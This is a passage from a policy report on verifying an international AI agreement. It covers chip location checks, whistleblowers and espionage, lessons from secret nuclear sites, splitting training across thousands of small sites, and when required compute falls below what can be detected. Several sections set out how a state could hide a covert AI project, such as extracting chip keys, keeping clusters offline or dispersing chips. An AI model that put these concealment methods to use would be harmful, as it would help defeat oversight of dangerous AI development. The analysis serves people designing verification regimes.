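Chips could also report their own location. Each would contain a secret digital key, and servers around the world would send it messages that only the holder of the key could answer, then time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers narrows down the area. An owner could delay replies to make a chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

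But if someone extracts the key, a computer near the server can respond in place of a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and say chips would probably need better protection against tampering. Manufacturers would have to build the feature into new chips or add a second processor to old ones, so it would not initially cover the millions of chips already sold.

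These checks are better at catching smugglers than at catching a state that hides chips on its own territory. Even a reply within one millisecond shows only that a chip is within 150 kilometers, so it could have moved from a declared building to a hidden one across town. Scher and Thiergart see this imprecision as an advantage, because a state can take part without revealing exactly where its chips are.

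A hidden chip could also stay offline and not respond to the verifier's checks. The verifier would then know that chip was missing, which helps balance the chip accounts, but would still have to find out whether it was broken, switched off or working somewhere else.

The debate about location checks in the United States is mostly about export controls. CNAS (2026) recommended location checks in May, along with stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory, to keep chips from reaching unauthorized users. The House Select Committee has urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. An international agreement would also have to cover chips that are not exported, including those Huawei makes for Chinese data centers.

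## Whistleblowers, espionage and the people a hidden project needs

Chip records can show that hardware is missing, and satellite images can show that a building has more cooling than it should need. Someone who works there can tell a verifier what the building is used for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the people who would know about an undeclared cluster. They include the researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered it, the builders, the technicians and guards, and the companies that supplied the chips and electricity. Finance, procurement and legal staff would also know something. If the chips came from declared stock, the people who diverted them would too.

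The table gives a rough estimate of how many people this takes. Meta announced in 2024 that its Louisiana data center, planned at about 2 gigawatts, would need 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent staff, or 2.5 and 0.25 per megawatt. Small sites need more staff per megawatt because some posts must be filled day and night, however small the cluster is. Each of these posts takes about five people, so keeping two technicians and two guards on duty takes about 20.

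For research without agents, the table uses 290 people, about the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. For research with agents, the table uses 30 people, enough to supervise the optimistic project's roughly 3,900 agents at the intervention rate assumed earlier. The numbers for officials, buyers and suppliers are guesses.

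| People | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and installers, at the peak | 20 | 35 | 350 | 1,750 |
| Technicians and guards | 20 | 24 | 55 | 195 |
| Officials, buyers and suppliers | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Total with 290 researchers | 350 | 390 | 775 | 2,400 |
| Total with 30 researchers and many agents | 90 | 130 | 515 | 2,100 |

Automation removes about three-quarters of the people from the smallest project but only about a tenth from the largest, where most are builders. A state could avoid much of the building work by converting an existing data center. It could also keep most workers from learning what the site was for, though an electrician who knew only that the building was full of AI chips would still be useful to a verifier.

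### Would agents replace the likeliest informants?

Researchers seem more likely than guards or electricians to report a secret project, because they understand what it is doing, many have friends abroad, and some have strong views about the danger. Many company employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, but signing a letter in California takes much less courage than informing on a government.

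A project that needs 30 researchers instead of 290 can choose the most loyal ones and watch them closely. It also has less reason to recruit, which lowers the risk that a candidate will refuse and then talk. But each remaining supervisor would probably see more of the project than a researcher in a large team, and so could reveal more.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring companies to train research agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone would have to remove this training before a covert project could use the agents, and that person could also become an informant. But a state could start from an open model that never had this training. An agent on a cluster with no outside connection also could not send a report.

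Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that automation gives verifiers one advantage, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. This helps at declared sites, but at hidden ones the AI agents are much harder to detect than the researchers they replace.

### Persuading people to talk

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish cooperative methods, which need the suspected state's help, from unilateral ones, which don't. Most ways of using people as sources work better with some cooperation, which a state with a hidden cluster has strong reason to withhold.

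Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protection for whistleblowers, four include human intelligence or interviews, and two include tracking where researchers work. A whistleblower can provide a hidden project's address, its purpose and the names of the people in charge. Scher would offer anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He would model the rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

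A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a penalty, so the other parties would have to fund whistleblower rewards themselves. They could afford large ones, such as one percent of the cost of a 100,000 H100e cluster, which is $50 to $80 million. Large rewards attract false reports, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when inspectors can confirm the allegation.

Getting a report out may be harder than finding someone willing to make one. Encryption doesn't protect people whose offices have cameras or whose computers the state controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that states regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Employees could also check their employer's declarations there and point out anything that didn't match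 what they knew.

The visits require a lot of cooperation, and a state wouldn't send staff from a site it denies having. They could still reach people at declared companies who had noticed something, such as a colleague who left for an unnamed government job or a server order that never arrived.

Interviews may expose people who are trying to keep the secret, because they have to keep their stories consistent with one another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher who fears that government would probably say less with its officials present.

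Better lie detection would make interviews more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, yet scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose a verifier tests 30,000 researchers, of whom 30 work on a covert project, with a method that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The method would flag 24 guilty researchers and about 3,000 innocent ones. Scher favors funding research into better methods and treating even weak results as a reason to investigate further. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* declines to recommend developing such technology, because governments could abuse it.

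### What outsiders can learn for themselves

A verifier can track known researchers and look for any who disappear. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier AI, which is few enough to track.

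Anyone can look up publications and professional profiles, but getting tax and employment records requires the host state's help. A lack of publications is also weaker evidence of a secret project than it was in 1942, because many AI researchers work for companies that publish little. If AI agents do the research, a project could operate with a few dozen people whose absence no one would notice.

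Financial records could reveal chip rentals, hiring and equipment purchases. Foreign banks and suppliers can provide some of these records without the state's consent, and public records have already exposed some chip smuggling. A government that pays domestic suppliers through its own banks leaves much less for outsiders to find.

States can intercept communications, known as signals intelligence, without permission. They could overhear an official arranging electricity for an unregistered site, or a technician complaining about a posting. US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means of verification, and an AI agreement could include a similar rule. But a hidden cluster can run without outside network connections, and careful staff can avoid discussing it by phone.

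Scher also suggests sting operations, in which an agency poses as a covert project to see which researchers offer to join or which chip owners offer to rent out their chips. These should work better against private groups than against a government that can choose its staff from its own security services.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap, spread huge amounts of disinformation and possibly undermine secure electronic communications. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. A state with a secret cluster running capable AI agents would be well equipped to do that.

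Whatever the source, someone then has to check the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors investigate suspect sites using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies. For AI, Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

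### Three secret nuclear sites

Secret nuclear facilities provide some evidence of how well all this works against a determined state.

| Site | Work began | Exposure | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran: uranium enrichment | About 2000 | August 2002 | An Iranian exile group named the site publicly, and commercial satellite images later helped to identify it |
| Fordow, Iran: uranium enrichment inside a mountain | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies had watched it for several years, reportedly with help from a human source |
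| Al Kibar, Syria: nuclear reactor | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer |

The public learned of Natanz about two years after work began and of Fordow after at least three. Intelligence agencies knew about Fordow earlier, and probably Natanz too. The Israeli and US governments took about six years to become confident that the building at Al Kibar was a reactor, and by then it was nearly finished. American analysts had already seen the building in satellite images, but its outer walls and roof hid the reactor's shape. Israel bombed the building in September 2007.

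A verifier of an AI agreement might not have that long. The first building at Horinger was running within 20 months. If exposure took as long as it did at Al Kibar, a project with 42,000 H100e could finish its work before being found, even if the work took the five years in the pessimistic estimate. Plan A's covert project needs about 14 years, so it would be much more likely to be found before it finished.

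None of these cases clearly depended on a scientist who decided to speak out. How the exile group learned about Natanz is still disputed, and an official's carelessness reportedly exposed Al Kibar. A covert AI project that used automation to replace most of its researchers would still have officials, so automation might protect the secret less than the drop in researchers suggests.

In other ways, the comparison with nuclear programs makes hidden AI research look too easy to detect. Nuclear programs need rare materials that emit radiation, and equipment that few companies make. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips.

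### Sites that nobody found

These three cases can't provide a detection rate, because a site enters the list only after someone finds it. The public record would look the same if states had built three secret sites in that period and other countries had found them all, or if states had built twelve and other countries had found a quarter of them. Epoch AI had the same problem when it estimated chip smuggling, and had to assume a detection rate.

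Baker reports that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures. But each system faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. Even if there were exactly three attempts and no hidden ones, a system that catches only half of violations would still have a perfect record one time in eight.

Sometimes outsiders later gain access to a country and discover what they had missed. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found a large uranium enrichment program that regular inspections and foreign intelligence had mostly overlooked. Baker notes that earlier nuclear safeguards, designed mainly for declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. But in all those cases, other countries discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon.

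Human sources can also report things that don't exist. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government relied partly on a defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. A false report of a hidden AI cluster could do serious harm if the other parties left the agreement or attacked the site before anyone checked.

### Published estimates for AI

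According to a passage that a reader quotes on its blog, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance, in its scenario, that a covert project both stays undetected and progresses fast enough to win. Because this estimate combines secrecy and speed, it doesn't show how likely detection is. If half of all undetected projects would be fast enough, fewer than 20% of projects could stay undetected. But the estimate would hold even if no covert project were found, provided only one in ten would be fast enough. The scenario's own project is slightly too slow to win, so the low estimate may reflect a shortage of chips as much as good intelligence gathering.

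One of the plan's co-authors separately thinks that other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e. The co-author is more confident that no such project could remain hidden by 2040, but this view depends on the lie detectors and other new tools that the scenario expects by then.

A critic of Plan A thinks there is an over 70% chance that espionage would uncover a covert project with around 100,000 hidden chips in a world that had dismantled its AI chip factories. The critic's reasons are mainly political, since countries that had destroyed their own chipmaking machines would be extremely serious about stopping anyone else. The critic doesn't support the figure with a calculation or past cases, and it shouldn't be applied to an agreement whose members were less committed to enforcing it.

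A simple model shows what such a number implies. Suppose each insider has the same small chance p of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(people × years)

The table applies this to the automated projects over ten years. It leaves out the builders because most would be gone after the first year or two.

| Cluster | Long-term insiders | Exposure if p is 1 in 1,000 | Exposure if p is 1 in 10,000 |
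|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 70 | 50% | 7% |
| 10,000 H100e | 94 | 61% | 9% |
| 100,000 H100e | 165 | 81% | 15% |
| 500,000 H100e | 385 | 98% | 32% |

The critic's 70% is right for a project with 100,000 H100e over ten years only if roughly one insider in 1,400 would expose it each year. That rate seems plausible, but so does one ten times lower in a state that watches its staff and can punish their families. Insiders also don't act independently, since a crackdown can frighten all of them and a scandal can turn many against the project.

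A project's duration matters as much as its size. If the project with 10,000 H100e needed only one year, its chance of exposure at the higher rate would fall from 61% to 9%. Human sources are therefore much more likely to expose a project that needs a decade to catch up than one that needs a year to take a dangerous model one step further.

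## Spreading the work over many small sites

A state that expects others to find one large hidden site could divide its chips among many small ones. How much research it could still do depends on how much data the sites must exchange. Agents are easy to spread across sites because they exchange text, small experiments are fairly easy to spread, and large training runs are hard to spread.

### What each site has to send

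A site that runs AI agents loads a copy of the model once. After that, the agents exchange only text, most of which can stay on site.

Each site needs enough memory for the whole model, because splitting a model between sites over the internet makes it slow. BigScience's *Petals*, a system that splits one model among volunteers' computers in this way, produces at most 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, a fifth of the speed assumed earlier for research agents. But a small site can still hold a good model. NVIDIA (2026) describes running frontier-class models on eight linked DGX Spark desktop computers.

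A small experiment runs at a single site, which receives code and training data and sends back results. The site's computing power limits the size of the experiments it can finish. At 40% of rated speed, 16 H100e perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations in a month, or 1/30,000 of the computation used to train Grok 4. A site with 1,000 H100e could test an idea at about 1/500 of Grok 4's scale.

In a large training run, chips normally exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. If several sites trained one model in the usual way, each would process its share of the data, send an update for every parameter, and wait for the combined result before starting the next step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long this would take for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion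 parameters. Each step would move about 5.4 terabytes through a site's connection, which would take eight days at a typical household upload speed, so the full run of 235,000 steps would take 5,000 years.

The table compares the data a site of roughly 16 H100e would send in a day. The last two rows use a 72-billion-parameter model that a group called Covenant AI trained over the internet.

| Work at one site | What the site sends | Rough amount per day |
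|---|---|---|
| 370 agents | Text | Up to 4 gigabytes |
| A small experiment | Results | Usually well under 1 gigabyte |
| A share of a training run, by Covenant's method | Compressed updates, about every 20 minutes | 140 gigabytes |
| The same share, by the usual method | Full updates, about every 40 seconds | 620 terabytes |

### Training over ordinary internet links

Covenant's method descends from DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a few dozen to 500 steps without communicating with the others. It then sends the total change in its parameters, and all the sites continue from the averaged model. This reduces communication but somewhat lowers the model's quality. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), the copies drift further apart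 the longer they train alone, so their average is a worse match for the model they would have produced by training together.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest completed test. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, or about 18 H100e. The sites alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update and carried the rest over to later rounds. Together with rounding the numbers sent, this shrank each update more than 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes.

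Covenant's model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Covenant's model did worse on several other tests. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the work out. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with Covenant's model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now. Training it took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the number used to train Grok 4.

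A newer version of DiLoCo makes such runs harder to interrupt, because when one group of chips fails, the others keep training (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google has used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). If a verifier closed one site in such a network, the run would slow down but continue.

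Other methods split the model itself among sites, so no site has to hold all of it. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 single chips at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center, or closer to 50% including the pauses to merge updates. The run lasted two days and covered only 1.1 billion tokens, far too few for a useful model. Cruz works for the company that built the system.

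Reinforcement learning is a part of modern training that divides much more easily. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The sites that generate the attempts work almost like sites running agents, though they also need regular copies of the updated model. Epoch AI cites a 2025 run, INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines doing the learning.

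Training a model across eight sites instead of one lowers its quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to 10,000 sites and estimates a factor of about six. It expects training over the internet to stay behind the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips. A state that already has the chips wouldn't face that obstacle.

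### A simulation with thousands of sites

MIRI has studied whether a network of sites, each within the 16 H100e limit in its draft agreement, could defeat that agreement. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated networks of such sites training one model together for up to two years over ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. The table gives the cheapest network for several targets.

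| Target in operations | What the target matches | Sites | Equivalent run at one efficient site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in MIRI's draft | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | 625 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 2,880 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
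| 10^26 | Threshold in a California law | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The targets already allow for the losses from infrequent, compressed updates. The fourth column also allows for the small memory at each site, which forces a large network to train a small model on far more data than is efficient. The network with 34 sites could perform the open run in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula.

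The fourth column doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. The largest network achieves only the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about a 24th of its estimate for Grok 4. Better methods would make the resulting model stronger than GPT-4, but the declared companies would have better methods too. Going from 625 sites to 4,706 raises the cost more than eightfold but less than doubles the equivalent computation.

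The largest network contains about 75,000 H100s. The same chips in one building, running at 40% of their rated speed, would perform about 1.9 × 10^27 operations in two years, about 90 times as many as the network.

These numbers are extrapolations. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, but the simulation applies them to networks with up to 250 times as many sites. With more pessimistic values for one kind of compression, the result for a network of 2,000 sites falls by about half. Rahman is much more confident that a network could cross the legal thresholds than about how good its model would be.

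MIRI's April summary of the work put the number of sites in the tens of thousands, many more than the 4,706 in the full report. The full report also estimates that the amended memory rule would add only about 50% to the cost of a 10^25 run, instead of nearly doubling it. The smallest network in the table and the two largest are already within the memory limit, so the rule would not affect them.

Cutting connection speeds from 100 to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run on such a network from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But Rahman rejects a limit on internet speeds because it would have to apply to ordinary households as well.

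### 50,000 H100e at one, 50 or 3,000 sites

Suppose a state has 50,000 hidden H100e, slightly more than the pessimistic project needs if it takes five years. The state could put them all in one place, divide them among 50 sites, or divide them among 3,000 sites, each close to MIRI's limit.

| | 1 site | 50 sites | 3,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per site | 50,000 | 1,000 | 17 |
| Power per site | 70 MW | 1.4 MW | 0.02 MW |
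| Cooling equipment outdoors | Large cooling towers or chillers | Chillers like a hospital's | An ordinary air conditioner |
| Largest experiment one site can finish in a month | A tenth of Grok 4's run | A 500th | A 30,000th |
| Equivalent of the largest training run in two years | 1.3 × 10^27 | Up to 6 × 10^26 | About 2 × 10^25 |
| Hardware lost if a verifier closes one site | All | 2% | 0.03% |

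The training figure for 50 sites uses Epoch AI's trend and assumes links fast enough to keep the chips busy. The figure for 3,000 sites comes from Rahman's network of 2,880 sites.

The three arrangements are almost equally good for agents, but the 3,000 sites are much worse for experiments if useful tests have to be fairly large. A test at a thousandth of Grok 4's scale takes 15 days at a site with 1,000 H100e and more than two years at a site with 17. About 60 of the smallest sites together have as many chips as the site with 1,000 H100e, but on Epoch AI's trend, splitting the test across them would take about 2.2 times as much computation. The test would then take about a month, and the state would get less than half as many such tests from the same chips.

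### Why many sites are harder to see

Dispersal is meant to defeat detection methods that look for buildings. Rahman expects sites below the threshold to escape heat sensors and electricity monitoring. Their internet traffic would probably not expose them either, since each site could send less data than an average American household's connection allows.

But dispersal also creates more sites to find, so it lowers the overall chance of detection only if each site is much less likely to be found than a single large one. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of finding the single large site within five years. If the work is instead split over 50 small sites, and the verifier finds them independently of one another, a 4.5% chance of finding each site gives the same 90% chance of finding at least one. With 3,000 sites, a chance of 1 in 1,300 for each is enough.

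Nobody knows whether at least 4.5% of small sites like these 50 could be recognized in satellite images. The recognition program mentioned earlier missed all four small data centers in its test. But a program that recognized a quarter of such sites would still miss four in a row about a third of the time, so the true rate could easily be above 4.5%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. About 180,000 commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers. In a country with that many, a method that recognized 5% of the hidden sites and wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would find two or three hidden sites and raise about 1,800 false alarms.

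If the work were spread over 3,000 sites, images would be almost useless, and the verifier would depend on luck or informants. A fire, a burglary or a dispute over an electricity bill might well expose one site in 1,300 over five years, but a foreign verifier might not hear about it.

Random inspections wouldn't help much, so inspectors need leads on which buildings to visit. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities, but the locations of those facilities were known. If a country has 6 million commercial buildings and 3,000 of them contain hidden chips, 18 random visits have less than a 1% chance of reaching one that does.

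### Why many sites involve more people

The argument against using many sites is that each one adds people, purchases and visits that could expose the project. In its April summary, MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a large network could stay secret, partly because technicians would have to visit every site.

Repairs give a rough idea of how many visits the sites would need. Rahman cites Meta's experience of about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. If the project's chips were H100s, it would have about one failure an hour. In a single building, a technician could walk to each one. Across 3,000 sites, if every failure needed a visit, technicians would make almost 8,800 trips a year, about three to each site.

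The number of insiders depends mostly on whether each site needs someone local. By the earlier staffing estimates, the project has about 95 central staff (officials, buyers and supervisors for the agents). A single site adds about 35 technicians and guards. Fifty sites with round-the-clock staff add about 1,000 people, plus perhaps one person per site to arrange the premises. For 3,000 sites, 100 traveling technicians might be enough, but each site might also have a landlord or caretaker who knows something unusual is there.

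The next table applies the earlier exposure model over five years. As before, p is the chance that any one insider exposes the project in a given year.

| Arrangement | Insiders | At least one site exposed if p is 1 in 1,000 | If p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site | 130 | 48% | 6% |
| 50 sites | 1,150 | Over 99% | 44% |
| 3,000 sites, traveling technicians only | 200 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 sites, one local person at each | 3,200 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

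The two estimates for 3,000 sites differ so much that the argument about people isn't enough to settle the question. A landlord who has seen only a locked room is also much less likely than a technician to report anything useful.

Dispersal doesn't reduce the risk that central staff will expose the project, because they know about all of it wherever the chips are. Over five years, the chance that at least one of the 95 central staff exposes it is 38% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. Dispersal also doesn't affect a count of missing chips. The verifier's accounts are short by 50,000 H100e in all three cases, and by more if the state buys extra chips to make up for inefficient training.

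### From one site to the rest

If a verifier finds one of 3,000 sites and learns nothing about the others, the project loses 0.03% of its hardware. The discovery threatens the rest only if something at the site leads to them, such as a network connection, a payment, a supplier who delivered the same equipment elsewhere, or a technician who also works at other sites.

In a simple model, the number of sites inspectors find depends on r, the average number of new sites that each searched site leads them to. If r is below 1, they find 1/(1 − r) sites on average before running out of leads. That is two sites when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9, a tiny fraction of a network of 3,000. If r is 2 and the links are random, inspectors have a four-in-five chance of finding about 80% of the network.

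Sites that only run agents or small experiments can go long periods without contacting one another. But sites training a model together have to exchange updates throughout the run, so each is likely to hold some record of where its updates go. Rahman thinks searching even one site can produce evidence that exposes the wider operation. Since training can survive the loss of a few sites, he recommends coordinated inspections across the suspected network rather than one site at a time.

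If the 50 larger sites trained a large model together, they would probably want faster links than the ordinary internet provides, and those links could also help a verifier find them. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial example in which 12 strands of leased optical fiber join two data centers 83 kilometers apart. A leased cable has a route, an owner and a contract, so a verifier who finds one end can often find the other.

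However, such cables are becoming less suspicious in themselves. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that shortages of power and cooling are pushing companies to spread large clusters across regions.

A government can also block access to many of these trails at home, where it may control the banks, the suppliers and the telephone company. Rahman rates whistleblower programs and a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private groups, but he rates the register as moderately effective against states and whistleblower programs as weak. His view is much more cautious than MIRI's in April.

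The hardest network to trace is therefore one that a state runs at home and uses only for agents and small experiments. It would work well for getting more out of a model the state already has, but poorly for building a new one, because the large tests and the final training run would require either a bigger site or links between the small ones.

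## When the compute needed falls below what can be detected

The sizes estimated so far assume today's hardware and methods. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips a project needs, and better chips keep reducing the electricity it uses. If this continues, the smallest significant project will eventually be smaller than the smallest one a verifier can reliably find. Until that date, called the crossing point, a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that no dangerous project exists, but afterward it is weak evidence.

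Koopmanschap and Barten describe a related "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. They look for it in three tasks: monitoring chips that inspectors already control, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. Finding hidden chips fails first, because smaller clusters look more ordinary, while tracking works for any number of chips. Monitoring also covers each chip individually, so a lower threshold adds more owners to watch but doesn't make the task difficult in a new way. If inspectors remained unsure, they could have the whole site switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate when searching will fail. Because progress may be easier on monitoring and tracking, they also don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on searching.

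### From 100,000 H100e to 10,000

The hardware a project needs after t years is roughly

C(t) = C0 / r^t

where C0 is what it needs today and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If D is the smallest detectable size, the number of years until the crossing point is

t = log(C0 ÷ D) ÷ log r

Suppose a significant project needs 100,000 H100e today, about half the pessimistic estimate, and satellites can find clusters as small as about 10,000 H100e. If r is 3, the project needs 33,000 H100e after one year and 11,000 after two, and drops below what satellites can find shortly after that. If r is 13, it drops below that level in about eleven months.

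Doubling C0 would delay the crossing by less than eight months at r = 3, so an error in the starting size matters less than an error in r. But the optimistic project, with 3,200 H100e, starts below the limit of 10,000 and is already too small for satellites to find reliably. That limit assumes that nobody is hiding the cluster. If concealment works for clusters of up to 100,000 H100e, which Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out, even the larger project has already reached the crossing point.

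Most estimates of r cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including a rate of 3 from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. Its own best guess is 10 for all stages of training combined. Two newer studies find slower progress: *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026).

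| Source | r | Years from 100,000 to 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, for small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 (1.5–64) | 2.1 (0.6–5.7) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 (2–50) | 1.0 (0.6–3.3) |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have few AI models to compare. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies that compute efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. The statistical models have problems too. The one in the 2024 paper assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor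 of nine.

### Why a 13-fold fall in price isn't r

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate measures what users pay to run a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins, so it can't be used directly for r.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall in cost of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which attributes most of the remainder to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation can make an existing ability very cheap, but someone has to train the larger model first. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which costs fell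 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Running models also accounts for only a small part of the hardware that research needs. If the agents in the earlier estimates needed a thirteenth of the hardware, the optimistic project would need about 5% less hardware overall and the pessimistic one about 1% less.

The price is a better guide for a project that only involves running an existing dangerous model. By Epoch AI's measure, open models that run on a personal computer are at most about a year behind the frontier, so the compute such a project needs may long ago have fallen below what can be detected.

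### More chips behind the same cooling towers

The smallest detectable size is really a number of megawatts. At the rate chips have been improving, the number of H100e behind a 10-megawatt load grows by about 26 to 41% a year. If h is this yearly growth factor, the formula becomes

t = log(C0 ÷ D) ÷ log(r × h)

With h at 1.32, the middle of that range, the crossing at r = 3 comes after 1.7 years instead of 2.1. The effect is larger when methods improve more slowly. At r = 1.57, the crossing comes after 3.2 years instead of 5.1. If methods stopped improving, better chips alone would bring the crossing in a little over eight years.

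This applies only to a project that can keep getting new chips. A hidden cluster of smuggled H100s needs as much power in its fifth year as in its first. Detection may also improve. If sharper thermal images lowered the detection limit from 10 megawatts to 5, they would offset about two and a half years of progress in chip efficiency.

### The case for an early crossing

On these numbers, satellite searches may work for only a few more years. The compute needed for a dangerous capability falls several-fold a year, while the amount that fits inside an ordinary-looking building rises. An agreement on data centers doesn't stop either trend, so a covert project will eventually fit inside such a building.

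This can happen soon only if three conditions hold, and all three are in doubt. Methods must keep improving even for people without ever-larger clusters, they must keep improving under an agreement, and the capability must still be dangerous by the time the hidden project reaches it.

### Do better methods need large clusters?

Estimates of r usually assume that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate and leaves testing it to later work.

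Gundlach and colleagues tested it by removing innovations from a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same quality. All the innovations together, including the change of basic design, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was under 100, compared with the 2024 paper's estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

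The researchers attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained models of several sizes using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at the weaker of two quality levels to 29-fold at the stronger. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. In logarithmic terms, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

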